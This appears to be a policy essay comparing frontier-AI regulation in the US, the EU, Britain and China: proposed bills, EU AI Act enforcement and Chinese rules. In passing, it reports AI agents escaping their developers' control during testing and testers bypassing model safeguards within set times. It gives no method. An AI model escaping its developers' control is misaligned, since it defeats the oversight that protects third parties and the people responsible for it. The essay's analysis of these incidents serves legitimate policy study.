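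They propose published criteria, a statute and court review. With published criteria, a lab would know in advance what makes a model too dangerous, and outsiders could check whether officials treated its rivals the same way. The statute would set who decides, on what evidence, and how long a decision lasts. In court, officials would have to defend their reasons to a judge who does not work for them.

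The parts depend on each other. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court asked mainly whether officials had adequate support for their judgement, and officials can easily pass that test when there are no clear criteria. Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for a judgment on its designation, while the June controls lasted 18 days. A law might therefore let officials act at once for, say, ten days, and require them to convince a judge before continuing. Under that limit, Lutnick would have had to justify his letter by 22 June.

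Some delays would be dangerous if a model were helping criminals hack hospitals, and a judge may not understand the evidence. An emergency power with a short time limit deals better with the danger of delay than with a judge's lack of expertise.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

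| Proposal | Backing | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside labs, liability for harm to outsiders, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

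Any of them would provide the statute. That alone could also make court review easier, because a new regulator would normally be subject to the ordinary rules for challenging agencies, whereas Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from most of those rules.

The proposals differ more on criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulator could block a model without binding safety standards to apply, so a lab might have to argue about an official's judgement, much as Anthropic did in June. The MONITOR Act is closest to the drug law of 1962, since a model would stay off the market until officials approved it. It would do the most to prevent a dangerous release and would also give the government the most control, so vague criteria would do more harm under it than under the other two.

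The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the agent incidents. Its evaluators would be like the inspectors who work at American nuclear plants, and might learn of an escaped agent in days instead of months. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a lab would have a financial reason to prevent break-ins even when prosecutors could not prove intent. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

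All three would give the new powers to the department that promotes American exports and whose secretary signed the June letter. A regulator there could face the same conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it that troubled the old nuclear and offshore drilling agencies. Published standards and access to the courts would limit the damage, whichever aim prevailed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

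Trump's own plan is less defined. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

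An intelligence director is a natural choice for someone worried about foreign hackers, because he sees classified evidence of their activity, but also for someone who wants the state to have first use of powerful models. Clayton's agencies would benefit from early access to models like Mythos, so he has less reason than an independent regulator to recommend limits on how the government uses them.

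If his February 2027 report recommends published criteria, an appeals process for labs and a way to deal with agents that escape their developers' control, the secrecy of 2026 will look more like the result of a government learning quickly. It would support the less flattering explanation if the report recommended only extending the government's early access, or if it were kept secret.

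## Europe, Britain and China compared

Most of the recent evidence about AI comes from one American administration, whose leaders disliked regulation before they took office. If AI regulation follows growth and control in general, the same pattern should appear under other leaders, other laws and weaker AI industries. The European Union is the hardest case for this view because it has the broadest AI law and its regulators are asking labs about agents that escaped their developers' control, a danger Washington has done little about in public.

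### France and Mistral

In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's draft AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves, so that European ones could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025).

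In the meantime France had gained a promising lab of its own, Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs and a founding member of his party. He warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much.

General-purpose models became much more capable between 2022 and late 2023, so a government worried mainly about danger should have become keener to regulate them. France became less keen once it had Mistral to protect, as industrial policy would predict. This happened a year before Trump's re-election, so American pressure cannot explain it. French officials may have had a better reason, since France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, but France had not held that view before Mistral existed.

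France lost the argument in December 2023, when negotiators kept binding rules for general-purpose models. Two months later it voted for the result, as did every other member state. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

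The episode is good evidence of what France wanted but poor evidence of what the EU did, because an EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments. One country can therefore fail to get its industrial policy into EU law.

### A withdrawn directive and later deadlines

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text, and France had indeed questioned the directive well before Trump's election. But the announcement came the same week that US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, and the withdrawal ended any chance of a compromise.

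People harmed by AI can still use a separate law on defective products, which covers software. But that law is weaker when an agent escapes, because the manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) attributes this point to Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels.

The EU then changed the AI Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, saying it would support companies while keeping the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents member governments, gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

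| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
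| A supervised test environment for companies in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the delays was partly a lack of knowledge. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following agreed technical standards, but these were unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

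The unfinished standards are a real reason for the delay, but they don't fully explain the final dates. The Commission first proposed making the length of the delay depend on when the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies selling software to screen job applicants can wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive a year earlier. Fixed dates help businesses plan, a benefit unrelated to missing knowledge.

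Supporters of the package also spoke openly about growth. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, quotes phrases such as "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the Act demands too much of companies, and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. So the amendments disappointed both Raposo, who wanted real deregulation, and people who wanted the rules on schedule.

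The pattern of delays could also reflect industrial policy. Many of the companies that make or use high-risk systems are European, and they got more time. The rules for frontier models fall mainly on American labs, and those rules were not delayed. But the difference could be practical, since the labs already had a detailed code of practice to follow and makers of high-risk systems had almost no standards. American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe also benefit from the delay. It isn't clear from the dates alone which reason mattered more.

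### What the Commission can do to a lab

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity. Officials can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, they can evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code. The office can also require a lab to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

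The Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the fines cover misleading answers and refusals of access as well as breaches of the safety duties.

A lab with €20 billion in yearly sales could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU, an order to withdraw all its models there would cost it about €96 million a week in lost sales, which would exceed the maximum fine after a little over six weeks. Either penalty is far more serious for a lab than the median American fine for a worker's death is for an employer.

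The EU's AI Act rules cover more than the dangers that most threaten the state. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control. By contrast, testing under Trump's June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities.

Staffing is a weaker point. In August 2026 the two units that enforce the Act had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). One report put the unit that deals with frontier models at 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Parliament that over 40 of the AI Office's more than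 140 staff worked there (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will grow by more than half. But the posts depend on future budgets, and new hires will start on one-year contracts, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

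The office has also had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that for some time after its launch in 2024, the office lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. It also reports that the office had recruited well-regarded researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's testing institute. By August 2026 the office had filled the adviser's post. An office that advertises for specialists and can't find them lacks expertise more than concern, though the governments that set EU salaries and budgets could help it hire.

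The AI Office also has a kind of dual mandate. An organisation chart from the European Commission shows units for innovation and for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" alongside those for safety and compliance. But the office promotes European AI and mostly polices American labs, so its two duties will conflict less often than those of the Minerals Management Service did. The conflict would grow if Mistral caught up with the American labs.

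### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. It asked developers of the most capable models additional questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" before the requests.

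The Commission's language became harsher as labs disclosed more incidents with their agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models. On 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its independent scientific panel to discuss loss of control, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

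OpenAI and Anthropic had each voluntarily given the office documents. Officials judged the documents insufficient and sent both labs formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The officials asked about outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether the labs run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

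On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after enforcement began, it had not fined either lab or ordered either to do anything.

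Four months is not slow by the Commission's standards. Its rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, it opened formal proceedings against X (formerly Twitter) that December, and it fined X in December 2025. At that pace, a fine over the agents would come in late 2028, after the labs had replaced the models several times.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both labs were testing their models when the agents escaped. Euronews presented the inquiries as a test of whether the Act applies to such cases. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gori replies that the Act is a product law centred on the moment a company puts something on the market, and that lawyers disagree about what officials can do before then. People familiar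 with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

A failure to report an incident may provide an earlier test of enforcement, because it is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and Soares writes that EU officials have admitted OpenAI failed to report one from May. If the exemption for research doesn't apply and the Commission still does nothing, it will be hard to attribute its inaction to a lack of evidence.

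### How far the EU counts against the claim

The Commission's inquiries are the strongest current evidence against the claim that AI regulation follows growth and control. The Commission opened them because misalignment had already caused harm. Officials are using a published law with stated duties, and labs can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. By comparison, Lutnick did not explain to Anthropic in June why its models needed a licence.

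The choice of targets is less convincing evidence that the Commission is responding to danger, because both labs are American and a government that put growth first would also single out foreign firms. But no escape by a Mistral agent has become public, so the Commission has not obviously spared a European lab that did the same thing. Mistral must follow the same Act and has signed the same code of practice as OpenAI and Anthropic.

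Investigating American companies could also be expensive for Europe, because Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair. Kraus reports that Trump has called European fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation" and that his administration lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. A Commission interested only in growth would have a strong reason to leave OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

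This is enough to refute the strong form of the claim, that danger plays no part in AI regulation, unless the inquiries are entirely a pretext. The middle form has not yet been refuted, because the EU has not slowed anyone down so far and its enforcement gives Brussels influence over an industry that Europe does not control. An order that kept a European model off the market for safety reasons would be much better evidence that the EU is responding to danger.

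The way the inquiries end may also indicate whether safety motivated them. A lab can offer to change its practices, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Safety will be the natural explanation if the promises concern test environments and incident reports, but not if a lab escapes punishment by promising to build data centres in Europe.

### What governments said at summits

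Government statements about AI changed in the same period, mostly in the opposite direction from European enforcement. In November 2023 Britain invited governments and labs to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration that described the dangers of frontier models in detail. At a second summit in Seoul in 2024, governments paid more attention to the use of AI across the economy.

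The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about investment. France announced €109 billion for AI projects. Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. CEPA says they argued that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that did not use the word "safety". Two years earlier the same group had begun work on a code of conduct that asked labs to test whether models could help with biological attacks or copy themselves. Kraus notes that in 2025 the leaders worried mainly about power grids and people missing out on the technology. At the next summit, in New Delhi in 2026, 91 countries endorsed a declaration that used neither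 "risk" nor "safety".

These documents are evidence of what governments wanted to say publicly. Anyone who dismisses the Bletchley declaration as mere rhetoric should also discount the silence in New Delhi. Six months after endorsing the New Delhi text, the EU gained the power to recall dangerous models, a power it could have delayed but did not. The EU joined others in talking about growth while keeping its most important safety powers on schedule, which is the reverse of the usual criticism that governments talk about safety and act for growth.

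### Britain

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, building on a taskforce with £100 million of public money. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. In the title of its announcement, the government promised to tackle security risks to "unleash growth", and on the same day it signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

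The institute's work changed less than its name. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had tested more than 30 models since 2023. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from about one in ten in early 2024 to one in two. Testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, though one developer had made this much harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

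That last result shows how testing can reduce danger without a law, since labs can use the findings to fix their safeguards. In July 2025 the institute and several partners also launched a £15 million fund for research on misalignment. A government that wanted only growth would have little reason to fund this research, and it would not obviously give ministers more power.

The institute has reported a budget of £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. That is about six times IFP's estimate of the budget for CAISI, the American testing centre, although Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's. Britain therefore has the best record on money and staff of any government discussed here.

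Britain does worse on the choice of instrument. The institute has no power to make a lab hand over a model or to stop a release. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and ministers repeated the plan that July. By August 2025, Kraus was reporting that the government was still delaying its AI legislation.

Concern for economic growth and relations with Washington explains Britain's delay in regulating frontier AI better than a lack of legal authority, expertise or agreement. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had put the bill back partly because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government had a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons, so it could give itself the legal authority. It also had one of the world's best public teams for testing models, so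 it knew more than most governments. There were real disagreements, above all about whether labs may train models on copyrighted work, but ministers could have separated that dispute from a short bill on frontier models.

Britain was also competing for investment. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, and for zones in which data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. That September, during Trump's state visit, the government announced £31 billion of investment from American technology companies. A law that American labs disliked might have put some of that money at risk.

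Britain spent money to learn about the danger but avoided rules that could have driven away investment. This fits the weak form of the claim, that danger matters less to governments than they say. It also fits the middle form fairly well, because testing costs far less than losing a data centre and gives officials early knowledge of powerful technology.

### Chinese rules for public AI services

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. In practice this works like licensing, because officials can keep a chatbot off the market by not registering it. The Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, counted 302 registered generative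 AI services by the end of 2024.

Chinese AI rules can be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. When officials talk about AI *anquan*, they may mean that a model should not help someone build a weapon, that hackers should not steal it, or that it should not criticise the Communist Party. A rule's details show which of these it covers more clearly than its title does.

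China's 2023 rules require a service's output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard turns these requirements into tests. Companies must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Eight of the risks concern core socialist values, though some of those, such as promoting terrorism, would worry any government. The other 23 include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets.

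A model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit stops companies from meeting the rules with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. This makes products more useful and also ensures that people who ask about Chinese politics get an approved answer.

The same rules protect the industry. A draft that regulators published in April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version required only that they take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and it exempted research and products not offered to the public. A lab can therefore train a very dangerous model without registering it, as long as the Chinese public can't use it. That exemption fits a law about what citizens read better than one mainly about catastrophic risk.

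| Rule | Control of speech | Industrial advantage | Prevention of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Political limits on output; registration | Exemptions for research and business tools | Companies must act against users who break the law |
| Security standard, 2024 | Tests of political answers | A limit on needless refusals | Tests for discrimination, privacy and other harms |
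| Labels for AI-generated content, 2025 | Censors can trace content more easily | Little | People can spot fakes and fraud more easily |
| Draft export controls, 2026 | None | Restricted models and methods stay in China | Stated as an aim |

China's controls on speech have sometimes set its companies back considerably. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole public until the end of August, after the authorities had approved it. During those five months, OpenAI kept improving ChatGPT and selling it abroad. The government's desire to control speech explains why it accepted that delay better than a desire for economic growth does.

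### State support and export controls

China also supports its AI industry directly. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That August the cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and similar tools in key fields by 2027. Local governments subsidise computing power for start-ups.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The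 ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

The draft looks mainly like protection of an industrial advantage. It would make it harder for a foreign company to acquire a restricted model and the methods behind it to build a competing business. Preventing misuse doesn't explain the design very well, because a criminal abroad could still use the model through a website, or download one that a Chinese lab had already published. Lutnick's June letter did almost the reverse, cutting off foreign users however they reached the models.

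The draft also gives officials more control over Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A lab planning to open a data centre in Singapore would need to tell the state first, regardless of what its model could do.

### The case that Chinese regulators pursue safety

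Some people who study Chinese policy closely think outsiders underestimate China's concern with danger. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued in *Time* in August 2025 that China was taking AI safety seriously. He pointed out that it had issued more national AI standards in the first half of that year than in the previous three years combined, and that regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

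Those removals came from a campaign that targeted, among other things, apps that undress people in photographs or copy faces and voices without consent. Such apps hurt people but don't threaten the Communist Party, and the EU banned some of the same uses a year later. Chinese regulators also removed services only because they were unregistered, so the total includes both prevention of misuse and state control.

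China's concern about larger dangers appears mostly in guidance. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee and its partners published a second version of their AI safety framework, which discusses loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The meeting was mainly about developing AI and making China more self-reliant in it.

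A sceptic can fairly answer that frameworks and speeches require little sacrifice. China's binding tests of 2024 cover political answers in detail but barely address whether a model can help to hack a power station. With the state's encouragement, Chinese labs also publish some of the world's most capable open-weight models, which anyone can modify to remove the safeguards.

On the other hand, Chinese officials can plead ignorance more plausibly than American ones. China's labs have generally been some months behind the frontier, so its officials have had less reason to test for dangers that appear there first. China also already has a working system of review before release, which American regulators lack. If Chinese officials added a serious test for biological or cyber misuse, they could enforce it immediately. Whether they add one will be better evidence of their priorities than another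 framework.

### The three governments on the five tests

The table applies the tests for inferring a government's priorities to Europe, Britain and China. Each entry gives the explanation that best fits the evidence, though in several cases another explanation fits almost as well.

| Test | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safety for the inquiries, which followed real incidents; growth and missing standards for the delays | Safety in 2023; growth for the later changes | Control of speech in 2023; rivalry with America in 2026 |
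| Who is hit and spared | Unclear: the inquiries concern American labs, but no similar European case is known | Nobody is hit | Control: public services need approval, while research and business tools escape |
| Instrument | Safety: published duties, evaluations, and fines that labs can challenge | Safety, but voluntary | Control: registration that officials can withhold |
| Ending | Too early for the inquiries | Growth: ministers delayed the bill | Growth: regulators softened their 2023 draft |
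| Money and staff | Mixed: 71 people in the enforcement units, with more planned | Safety: a well-funded testing institute | Mostly growth |

The claim fits China best and the EU least, although the Chinese state seeks to control speech at least as much as labs. The differences do not simply follow the size of each government's AI industry. The EU has little industry to protect and regulates most strictly, as one would expect. But Britain has avoided binding rules even though it has no independent frontier lab, since Google owns London-based DeepMind. Britain's wish for American investment seems to have had much the same effect as a domestic industry would.

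### Washington and Beijing on guardrails

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written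 statement released after the talks.

Both governments have a reason to want guardrails even if they care only about power, because an AI system that escaped human control could start a war neither had chosen. They also have reasons to promise more than they deliver, since neither can easily check whether a person approved the other's military decisions, and each would lose if it alone slowed down.

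The incident channel is a more practical test. A government that used it to report an escaped agent would be admitting a weakness to its main rival to make both countries safer, and the pursuit of growth and control does not explain that kind of sacrifice. In the weeks around the Shenzhen meeting, both governments instead accepted some lost business to keep technology from foreign competitors. China proposed limits on its own companies' AI exports, and the United States restricted Chinese labs' remote use of American chips.
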